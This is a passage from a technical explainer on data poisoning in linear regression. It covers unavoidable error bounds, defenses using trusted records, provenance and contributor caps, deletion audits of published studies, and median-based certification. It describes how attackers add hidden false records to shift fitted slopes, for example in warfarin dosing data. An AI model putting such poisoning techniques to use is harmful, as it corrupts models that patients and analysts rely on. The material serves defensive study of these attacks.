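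BayesClean did better than most of the other defenses when more than about 20% to 30% of the records were false, even when the attacker tried to avoid detection. Its gain was steadier than theirs across poisoning rates and sometimes rose with the rate. At low rates, against attacks not designed to avoid detection, it was competitive but not clearly better. The comparison favors BayesClean at the highest rates, because a defense that discards 40% of the records cannot remove all the false ones when they make up 45%. Gains were often negative when the researchers used the same defenses to protect neural networks.

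The five-record example shows a weakness of BayesClean when few records are false. The false records lie about 1.5 predictive standard deviations from the poisoned line, so BayesClean would remove all five. It would also remove about 60 genuine records and keep the 40 closest to the poisoned line. Even with every false record gone, refitting would raise the slope only from 0.44 to about 0.45, because the filter would have selected the remaining records for their agreement with the corrupted fit.

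### An error that no method can remove

A better filter might catch the five records at x = 0.7, since they form an unlikely cluster. Other false records are impossible to identify from the data. Suppose the true slope is either 0.60 or 0.443, both lines pass through the middle of the data, and there are five false records for every 100 genuine ones. If the slope is 0.60, the attacker can add the records that would be more common with a slope of 0.443, in the numbers needed to make up the difference. If it is 0.443, he can do the reverse. Both mixtures then have the same distribution, so no method can tell which line is true, even with unlimited data. Whatever slope a method returns is off by at least 0.079 in one of the two cases.

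The size of this gap follows from how much the two clean distributions overlap. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. As the 2026 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues explains, an attacker who controls a share ε of the data can make two distributions indistinguishable whenever this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). For two lines whose slopes differ by δ, with a normally distributed feature of standard deviation s and normal noise of standard deviation σ, the distance is

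(2/π) arctan(δs / 2σ)

Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives the largest gap that the attacker can hide. Half of it is an error that no method can avoid in the worst case:

(σ/s) tan( (π/2) × ε/(1 − ε) )

For small ε, this is about 1.6εσ/s. The table uses the example's values, σ = s = 0.1. Its last column shows how many clean records alone would give an equally large standard error.

| Poisoning rate | Largest hidden gap in slope | Unavoidable error in slope | Clean records with the same standard error |
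|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.016 | 3,970 |
| 2% | 0.06 | 0.032 | 970 |
| 4.8% | 0.16 | 0.079 | 160 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 32 |

At 2%, a dataset of any size therefore guarantees no better accuracy than a clean one with about 970 records.

The false records in this attack look ordinary. On average they lie about 1.25 standard deviations from the mean of x and 1.25 from the true line, and only about one in seven is more than two standard deviations from the line. OLS fitted to the mixture gives a slope of 0.52, halfway between the two candidates, so no robust method can guarantee a smaller error against this attack. The five records at x = 0.7 move the OLS slope twice as far, to 0.44, but they leave evidence that a good method could use in a large dataset.

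### What the lower bound assumes

The same argument explains why, with many features, the optimal rate in Chao Gao's *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth* includes a permanent error of order σε. The proof assumes normally distributed features, normal noise independent of them, and Huber's contamination model. *Robust and Tuning-Free Sparse Linear Regression via Square-Root Slope* (2022) notes that the lower bound also holds for stronger adversaries, since more power cannot make the attacker's task harder.

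Gao's paper gives separate rates for prediction error and coefficient error. The prediction rate does not depend on how much the features vary or how they are correlated, but the coefficient rate gets worse when some combination of features varies little. This is why the slope error in the table is proportional to σ/s.

For ordinary predictions, the unavoidable harm from corrupting a few percent of the records is small. At 2%, the typical added error is about 3% of the noise's standard deviation, and the MSE rises by about 0.1%. If warfarin doses scatter around a model's predictions with a standard deviation of 12 mg a week, the added error is about 0.4 mg a week. The damage in the experiments was much larger because the attackers exploited weaknesses in particular fitting methods. For rare groups such as the gene carriers, however, the unavoidable errors can reach tens of milligrams, because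 a feature that equals 1 for only one patient in 50 is far from normally distributed.

A small number of false records may not matter at all compared with sampling error. If a model uses s of p available features, Gao's results imply that the best method can absorb a number of false records of the order of

√(n s log(ep/s))

before its accuracy changes by more than a constant factor. For 10,000 records and a model that uses 10 of 100 features, this is about 570, ignoring constants. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a high breakdown point does not guarantee this accuracy, although a method with this accuracy must have a high breakdown point.

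*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that Gao's method for reaching the limit needs exponential computing time and on the order of d/ε² records, which is about 420,000 with 167 features and 2% corruption. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gave the first algorithm that reaches an error of order σε in practical time. Earlier fast methods had errors larger by a factor of at least about √log(1/ε), which is about 2 at 2% corruption. The new algorithm requires uncorrelated features with equal variance and an attacker who only adds records. For the related problem of estimating a mean, there is evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid the extra factor when the attacker can inspect the data and replace records.

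False responses unrelated to the features cause no permanent error. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) gives an expected coefficient error on the order of 1/√(n(1 − ε)²), so corrupting half the responses increases the error about as much as losing three quarters of the records. The permanent error returns if the attacker can choose whose responses to falsify. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) prove this for an attacker who changes no feature values but concentrates the corruption on selected records, with only the average rate held at ε. Protecting the features therefore isn't enough if a contributor can decide which patients' doses to change.

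### A small set of trusted records

Because the two mixtures are identical, a defender needs information from outside the pooled data to tell which explanation is correct. One source is a set of records checked against the original charts. The defender needs fewer of these records when the competing explanations are further apart. In the gene-carrier example, the true dose is either 20 or 65 mg a week. If individual doses scatter by 12 mg, a single verified carrier's dose is closer to the correct value 97% of the time. To choose between slopes of 0.60 and 0.443 with 95% reliability, the defender would need about 440 verified records.

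With that many verified records, a defender might consider fitting the model to them alone. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, analyze this choice for data whose records have different known probabilities of corruption. They were thinking of cases such as biomedical datasets pooled from several institutions. Their method picks a cutoff t, discards every record with a higher probability of corruption and applies a robust fit to the remaining N(t). For linear regression, its squared error is at most of the order of

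σ² × (d/N(t) + t²)

and the best cutoff minimizes this sum. Suppose there are ten features, 100,000 pooled records with a 5% chance of corruption and 1,000 verified ones. Ignoring constants, using everything gives 0.0026σ² and using only the verified records gives 0.01σ², so the pool is worth keeping. With 10,000 verified records, the second figure falls to 0.001σ², and the defender should discard the pool.

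The known upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, so better methods may exist when there are many features. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that other methods already outperform theirs in the extreme case where only a few records are trusted and most of the pool is corrupt. Their method also requires the corruption probabilities, though estimates within a constant factor are enough.

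Trusted records can also help find false ones. The DUTI method, from *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* (2018), looks for training responses that explain why the fitted model gets trusted records wrong, and proposes corrections. The paper warns that a wrong prediction for a trusted record does not prove the training data are false. The true relationship may be curved, or the training data may contain few similar cases.

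Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested DUTI with trusted records equal to about 3% of each training set. It generally did well, including against stealthy attacks, but did poorly on the Boston Housing dataset. This may be because it had only eight trusted records there, too few to check the coefficients of all 13 features.

### Records of origin and limits on contributors

Knowing who supplied each record can expose false records that can't be detected in the pooled data. Suppose 21 hospitals each contribute 100 records, and one of them submits only the perfectly hidden false records from the example with a true slope of 0.60. A line fitted to each honest hospital's data has a slope near 0.60, with a standard error of 0.10, but the dishonest hospital's slope is about −0.27. OLS on the pooled records gives 0.52, while the median of the 21 slopes is still close to 0.60. To stay within two standard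 errors of the others, the dishonest hospital would have to submit data with a slope of at least 0.40, which would lower the average of the 21 slopes by only 0.01.

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves a general version of this result. If the learner knows each record's source and fewer than half of the sources are dishonest, enough data can reduce the error as far as desired. Applying a robust method to the merged data cannot guarantee this. A registry that deletes the names of contributing hospitals before analysis therefore gives up this defense.

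Comparing slopes across sources is less reliable when the sources genuinely differ. Hospitals treat different populations, and a clinic whose patients have unusual genotypes may produce an unusual slope. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) allows honest sources to differ slightly, within a stated limit. Comparison is also difficult when a source supplies few records, since a slope fitted to ten patients is too imprecise to judge. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) notes that sources with many records are often hard to find, and looks for methods that work with smaller batches.

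Records of where data came from are useful only if nobody can forge them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) proposes cryptographic checks that show where training data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The same approach protects the training software, the finished model and the test set. These checks would stop an outsider from altering stored doses, but a research coordinator who invents a patient can sign that record as validly as a real one, though the signature still shows who submitted it. After a model starts making suspicious errors, methods like the one in *UTrace* (2024) can help investigators trace an attack to its source.

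A cap on each contributor's share limits the damage even if nobody detects the attack. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) in effect applies such a cap by using the same number of records from every source and ignoring the rest. If a cap reduces a dishonest hospital's share of a dataset from 10% to 2%, the error that no method can avoid falls by more than 80%. The upper bound on the typical error under OLS falls by only 57%, because it depends on the square root of the ratio of false to clean records.

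The cap also discards genuine data from large honest hospitals, although an analyst can reduce this loss by giving their records less weight instead of deleting them. The cap has to apply to whoever controls the records. In the warfarin data, a cap of 2% on individual contributors would not stop an attacker who controlled a whole research group's database or could register under several names.

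## Measuring how many records a result depends on

Someone who receives a dataset often cannot tell whether it is clean, but two tools can help without identifying any false records. A deletion audit finds the smallest number of records in the dataset whose removal would reverse the sign of a fitted coefficient, and with it any conclusion based on that sign. A certificate proves that a training method's prediction will stay within stated limits unless an attacker corrupts more than a stated number of records.

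### The influence approximation

An analyst could in principle try every set of records. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that removing every possible set of four records from 400 would mean more than a billion fits, or over 33 years at one second each. They instead give each record a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the coefficient changes as that weight changes. For OLS, this rate is the record's influence score:

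ψᵢ = the coefficient's entry in (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the record's residual from the fit to all the data. This is the shift formula for a single record without its denominator. Adding up the scores of several records estimates the effect of removing them together, so the most influential set of k records is simply the k with the largest scores in the relevant direction. The method needs one fit and a sort, and a second fit without the chosen records checks the answer.

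Suppose ten households receive a loan. Four of them then gain $5 in weekly profit and six lose $1, while ten households without a loan gain nothing. The loan coefficient is the difference in averages, $1.40. Each household that gained $5 has a score of (5 − 1.4)/10 = 0.36, so the approximation predicts that removing three of them leaves a coefficient of 0.32 and that removing a fourth is needed to make it negative. Removing three is actually enough, because the remaining seven borrowers have one gain of $5 and six losses of $1, an average of −$0.14. The approximation misses this because it divides by the original ten borrowers instead of the remaining seven. Refitting the regression without a given set of records can confirm that removing them reverses the sign, but it cannot rule out that a smaller set would also do so.

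Broderick and colleagues show that fragility depends on the size of the coefficient relative to σ/s, where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals and s is that of the feature. If the residuals and the feature are normally distributed, removing the most influential 1% of records moves the slope by about 0.04σ/s regardless of the dataset's size, while the standard error, σ/(s√n), shrinks as the number of records n grows. With σ = s and a million records, a slope of 0.03 is 30 standard errors from zero, but removing the most influential 1% would reverse its sign. A result can therefore be fragile even without outliers or a wrong model. In a large enough dataset, a finding of no significant effect is always fragile, because moving the estimate by a few standard errors makes it significant.

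The approximation is unreliable when a large share of the data would have to be removed. In a dataset of 100 records around the line y = 0.2 + 0.6x, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both x and the residuals, the scores of all the records whose removal would lower the slope add up to only about 0.32. The approximation therefore finds no set of any size that reverses the sign of the 0.60 slope, although removing roughly a quarter of the records would do so. Broderick and colleagues warn that when the approximation finds no such set, this means only that no small set exists.

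### Health insurance, cash transfers and small loans

In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program, to low-income adults. A year later, lottery winners reported better health than other applicants on all seven measures that Broderick and colleagues examined. The estimated effects were 2.4 to 5.8 standard errors from zero. The table gives the number of survey respondents whose removal changes each OLS result.

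| Health measure | Removals that reverse the sign | Share of records | Removals that end significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health good or better | 286 | 1.22% | 163 |
| Health not poor | 156 | 0.67% | 101 |
| Health stable or improving | 198 | 0.85% | 106 |
| Days without limits from poor health | 74 | 0.34% | 11 |
| Days of good physical health | 88 | 0.41% | 20 |
| Days of good mental health | 124 | 0.57% | 42 |
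| Not depressed | 123 | 0.53% | 43 |

For five of the seven measures, removing 1% of respondents or fewer produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. These are worst cases, and losing a random 1% would barely change the results. The results are probably more fragile because the regressions weight respondents unequally. Winning the lottery raised the share of people in good health by 3.9 percentage points. If there were about as many winners as losers and all respondents had equal weight, reversing that difference would take more than 400 removals instead of 286.

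Broderick and colleagues also audited seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) later calculated the exact minimum number of records on which each trial's result depends.

| Trial | Households | Effect on profit (standard error) | Removals found by approximation | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
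| Bosnia | 1,195 | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 13 |
| Ethiopia | 3,113 | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 1 |
| India | 6,863 | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 6 |
| Mexico | 16,560 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 1 |
| Mongolia | 961 | −0.3 (0.2) | 16 | 15 |
| Morocco | 5,498 | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 11 |
| Philippines | 1,113 | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 9 |

In Mexico, removing one household changes the estimated effect of loans on profits from a loss of $4.55 every two weeks to a gain of $0.40. This change of sign matters little, because none of the seven original estimates was statistically significant. It is more serious that removing 15 Mexican households, less than 0.1% of the sample, produces a statistically significant gain of $7.03. Anyone who treats the original result as good evidence that loans do not raise profits is therefore relying on very few households.

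Removing outliers beforehand does not guarantee a robust result. A study of Progresa, a Mexican program of cash transfers to poor households, excluded households with recorded consumption above 10,000 pesos. It found that the program also raised consumption among ineligible, "non-poor" households in the same villages. Broderick and colleagues could make that effect insignificant by removing three households in either of the two main periods, and could reverse its sign by removing 21 in one and 30 in the other. The effect on poor households was much more robust, since reversing it took 345 removals in one period and 697, or 6.6% of the records, in the other.

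### Groups that a greedy search misses

Because of masking, scores calculated once can understate the combined effect of a group of records. A greedy search reduces this problem by removing the most influential record, refitting the model, and repeating. It can still fail if no single removal looks useful.

In the gene-carrier example, 20 of the 1,000 patients are carriers who need exactly 20 mg of a drug, and everyone else needs 35 mg. Every residual is zero, so every influence score is zero. An analyst can remove any 19 carriers and the coefficient stays at −15. Removing the twentieth as well leaves no data on carriers, so any coefficient, positive or negative, fits the remaining data equally well.

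Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, built datasets of 1,000 records on the same principle. A small group supplied all the information about one feature and lay almost exactly on the fitted model. Removing that group alone erased the feature's effect, but the greedy search largely missed it. For the smallest groups, the search removed about 30 times as many records as a method that looked for jointly influential sets.

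The same failure occurred in real data on house prices in 506 Boston census tracts. Moitra and Rohatgi estimated the effect of zoning for large lots while controlling for crime. The greedy search removed 90% of the tracts before the effect disappeared, but their method needed to remove only 27%. Those were all the tracts with any large-lot zoning, and they all had low crime rates. The effect cannot be estimated from the other 73%, because none of them had such zoning.

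An audit that relies on a search can therefore make a result look much safer than it is. Freund and Hopkins found that researchers had published counts from such searches as if they were minimums. A study of incarceration in the American South reported that changing its conclusion would require removing at least 19% of its 504 records. Freund and Hopkins found that removing 28 records, less than 6%, was enough.

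### Exact answers and proven minimums

Freund and Hopkins give a fast, exact method for a regression with one yes/no feature, such as whether a household was offered a loan. The coefficient is the average response in the "yes" group minus the average in the "no" group. To lower it as much as possible with k removals, an analyst removes the highest responses from the "yes" group and the lowest from the "no" group. A computer can try every way of dividing the k removals between the groups. If k removals can reverse the sign, so can k + 1, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest k. This method produced the exact microcredit counts and can handle millions of records.

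With more features, Freund and Hopkins use a commercial solver, which searches for small sets of records and tries to prove that no smaller set exists. The solver matched the exact answers for microcredit. On studies with dozens or hundreds of features, it found small sets but did not prove a useful lower bound on the minimum size.

They also tested a spectral method, which calculates a minimum without searching through sets. It relies on the fact that k numbers cannot add up to more than √k times the square root of their summed squares. The average squared pull of all the records therefore limits what any k of them can do together. To change a coefficient by Δ, the removed share must be at least

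k/n ≥ Δ² / (√(C₁v) + |Δ|√C₂)²

Here v is the coefficient's diagonal entry in the inverse of M, the average of xxᵀ. C₁ limits the average squared product of residual and features in any direction, and C₂ limits how concentrated the feature values are in a few extreme records. For a large, normally distributed dataset with σ = s and a slope of 0.60, the formula gives a proven minimum of 8% of records to remove, while the true figure is about a quarter. On 1,000 simulated records with four features, the method gave a proven minimum of 102 records, and no other method gave one. The smallest known set had 409. The method was weak on real data, giving a minimum of 3 for Bosnia, where the exact answer is 13.

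*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gives much better lower bounds on the number of records that must be removed to change a result. It splits the effect of a removal into two parts. The first is the sum of the removed records' influence scores, and sorting the scores gives the worst case. The second is a correction for how removals change XᵀX, and the algorithm calculates a limit on this correction that holds for every set of a given size. A second version of the algorithm treats categorical features separately, because removing every member of a category leaves its coefficient undetermined. The lower bounds require no assumptions about the data.

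| Regression | Records | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, non-poor, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor, second period | 3,769 | 21 | 17 |
| Cash transfers, poor, third period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Political freedom and reported GDP | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Oregon, health good or better | 23,361 | 257 | 77 |
| Oregon, days without limits from poor health | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

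The counts for Oregon and the cash transfers differ slightly from those of Broderick and colleagues. For the seven Oregon measures, the smallest known set is 3.3 to 3.8 times the proven minimum, and the true number could lie anywhere between the two. It is at most 1.1% of the records, so these results are fragile wherever it falls in that range. For the GDP study, which has 209 coefficients, the proof rules out any set smaller than 0.7% of the data.

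It is unclear whether fast exact audits are possible with many features. Moitra and Rohatgi studied a version of the audit that can remove fractions of records. They proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, any exact method must take time that grows as n to a power at least roughly proportional to the number of features. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The conditional result is still valid, but without its assumption it no longer shows that exact audits must be slow. But the refutation doesn't provide a faster audit, and Moitra and Rohatgi's own exact algorithm takes time that can grow as n to a power proportional to the cube of the number of features.

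### Fragile results and well-behaved data

Azar and colleagues proved that OLS withstands the removal of a negligible share of records when the data are well-behaved, a result that seems to conflict with these audits. They tested how the effect grows with the number of removals on a well-behaved dataset of 442 diabetes patients. The largest change they found in the coefficient for body mass index grew roughly in proportion to (k/n) log(en/k), as their theory predicts, where k is the number of records removed and n is the total number of records.

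If removing a handful of records overturns a result, something about the data is probably unusual. In the cash-transfer data, the 21 non-poor households whose removal reversed the effect in one period had extreme consumption, averaging 2,670 pesos compared with 226 for the whole group. In the GDP study, each record is one country in one year, and the influential records came mostly from a few countries and from the first and last years. Such records are correlated, so 110 of them contain less information than 110 independent records would.

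Azar and colleagues then repeated the audit with Huber regression. They used a greedy search, so the counts below are the sizes of the sets it found, and smaller sets may exist.

| Households and period | OLS effect (pesos) | Removals | Huber effect (pesos) | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, second | 28.7 | 314 | 22.1 | 817 |
| Poor, third | 32.5 | 555 | 26.0 | 1,145 |
| Non-poor, second | 23.2 | 21 | 11.2 | 124 |
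| Non-poor, third | 21.1 | 26 | 13.4 | 162 |

In the GDP study, the number of removals rose from 110 to 170. Azar and colleagues take the similar Huber estimates as support for the original cash-transfer findings. That is convincing for poor households, but the estimated effect for non-poor households fell by more than a third in one period and by half in the other. Much of the average gain came from a few households with very high consumption. Whether to count those households depends on whether the question is about total consumption or a typical household.

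Small effects and unequal survey weights are the more likely causes of the Oregon results. Neither extreme responses nor Huber regression can account for them, because the responses are yes/no answers or numbers of days out of 30, and none can lie far from the rest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because removing a fixed share of the data, even 1%, shifts the coefficients by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows. If the true effect is smaller than that shift, the result is fragile even when nothing is wrong with the data.

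### Passing an audit does not protect against added records

Removing records can only eliminate influence already present in the data, whereas an added record can have any leverage and residual that the system accepts. As Broderick and colleagues point out, a regression can pass a deletion audit even though adding one sufficiently extreme record could move its coefficients without limit.

Suppose the 100 records with a standard deviation of 0.1 in x lie exactly on the line y = 0.2 + 0.6x. An analyst can remove any 98 of them and still get a slope of 0.60, provided the remaining two have different values of x. But adding three records at (1, 0) changes the slope to −0.07. If the responses instead scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, making the slope negative takes about 25 removals but still only three additions.

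An audit is more useful once the false records are in the data. Here, removing any one of the three makes the slope positive again, so the analyst would see that the negative slope is fragile. A proven minimum number of removals gives stronger assurance. If reversing a sign takes at least 77 removals and an attacker added fewer than 77 records, removing the attacker's records would not reverse the sign, so the clean data must give the same sign.

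That argument covers only the sign of the coefficient, which could still be several times too large or too small. It requires a proven minimum number of records, since a greedy search may have missed a smaller set. It also fails if the attacker altered or deleted genuine records, because removing the false ones does not restore the originals.

An attacker who adds enough records can make a false result look robust. Adding 40 records at (1, 0) to 100 evenly spread ones changes the slope from 0.60 to −0.14. Making the slope positive again requires removing 16 of the 140 records, or 11%, so the false result would look very robust by the standards of the economic studies.

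### The median of separate models

A certificate has to cover any corruption up to a stated number of records, including additions. One way to get this guarantee is to divide the training records into 11 parts, fit a separate model to each and use the median of their predictions. Each record belongs to one part, so it can affect only one model. Five false records can spoil at most five models, leaving at least six clean ones. The median is the sixth-largest prediction, so five false predictions cannot move it above the highest clean prediction or below the lowest.

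Suppose the 11 models predict weekly doses of 31, 32, 33, 34, 34, 35, 35, 36, 37, 38 and 39 mg for a patient. The median is 35 mg. If an attacker makes the five models with the lowest predictions each predict 1,000 mg, the median rises to 39 mg and the average to about 475 mg. With fewer corrupted records, the attacker can move the median only within a narrower range.

| Corrupted records | Lowest possible median (mg) | Highest possible median (mg) |
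|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 34 | 35 |
| 2 | 34 | 36 |
| 3 | 33 | 37 |
| 4 | 32 | 38 |
| 5 | 31 | 39 |
| 6 | No limit | No limit |

The argument also works in reverse, for data that may already contain false records. If the models trained on the suspect data give these 11 predictions and at most three records are false, clean data would have given a median between 33 and 37 mg.

Hammoudeh and Lowd based certified regression on the median in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022). A limit on a median prediction can be proved by counting the models on each side of the limit. Nine of the 11 models predict less than 37.5 mg. To push the median above that, an attacker must change at least four of those nine predictions, so the limit holds against any three corrupted records. This method works for any type of model and any distribution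 of data.

The guarantee fails if one record can affect several parts. For example, if the first 100 records form one part and the next 100 another, inserting a record at the top of the list moves a record across every boundary. Assigning each record by a fixed rule based on its own contents avoids this. Scaling can cause the same problem, since one extreme value changes the range of a whole column. The defender must set the scaling limits in advance or scale each part separately.

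Splitting the data also reduces accuracy somewhat. If each part has many records per feature and the errors are normally distributed, the median of 11 models has about 23% more sampling error than one model fitted to all the data. The loss is much larger with many features. To withstand the 66 false records in the warfarin attack by Müller and colleagues, a defender would need 133 parts of about 25 records each, and OLS cannot fit 177 features to 25 records. Guarantees would also be weak for patients with rare genotypes, because many parts would contain no similar patients and the models' predictions for them would vary widely.

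A defender can protect against more corrupted records by putting all of each contributor's records in the same part. With the 59 warfarin contributors divided among 11 parts, five dishonest contributors could spoil at most five models, however many records each submitted. The median prediction would still lie within the range of the clean models' predictions.

### Certifying the training process

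Other methods certify an ordinary model without splitting its data, by following training step by step and calculating how far an attacker could move the coefficients. Most use approximations that never underestimate this movement but may overestimate it too much to be useful. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead expresses the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. If a solver finishes, it returns the most damaging attack and a proof that no other attack is worse.

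Using a solver to find the worst possible attack does not reduce the model's accuracy, because training stays the same, but it takes so much computation that it works only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested linear models on three datasets with 80 to 320 training records and at most ten features, and limited the solver to one hour per problem. On an artificial classification dataset of 100 records, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. With six or more, it returned only a valid upper limit on the damage. Earlier approximate methods guaranteed nothing on these small datasets, with a certified accuracy of 0%.

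The regression test used 320 diabetes patients and an attacker who could change 50 responses by a limited amount. The worst attack made the training error swing up and down instead of settling. The attacker aimed to disrupt training, so the result does not limit the error in any patient's prediction. The certificates also assume fixed starting coefficients and a fixed order of records, and they apply to a model trained in small steps. OLS has an exact formula that needs neither assumption. Its ceiling of (p/n)R²/4 already limits the rise in average error on the clean training records for any dataset size, although it gives little information about the error for any single patient.
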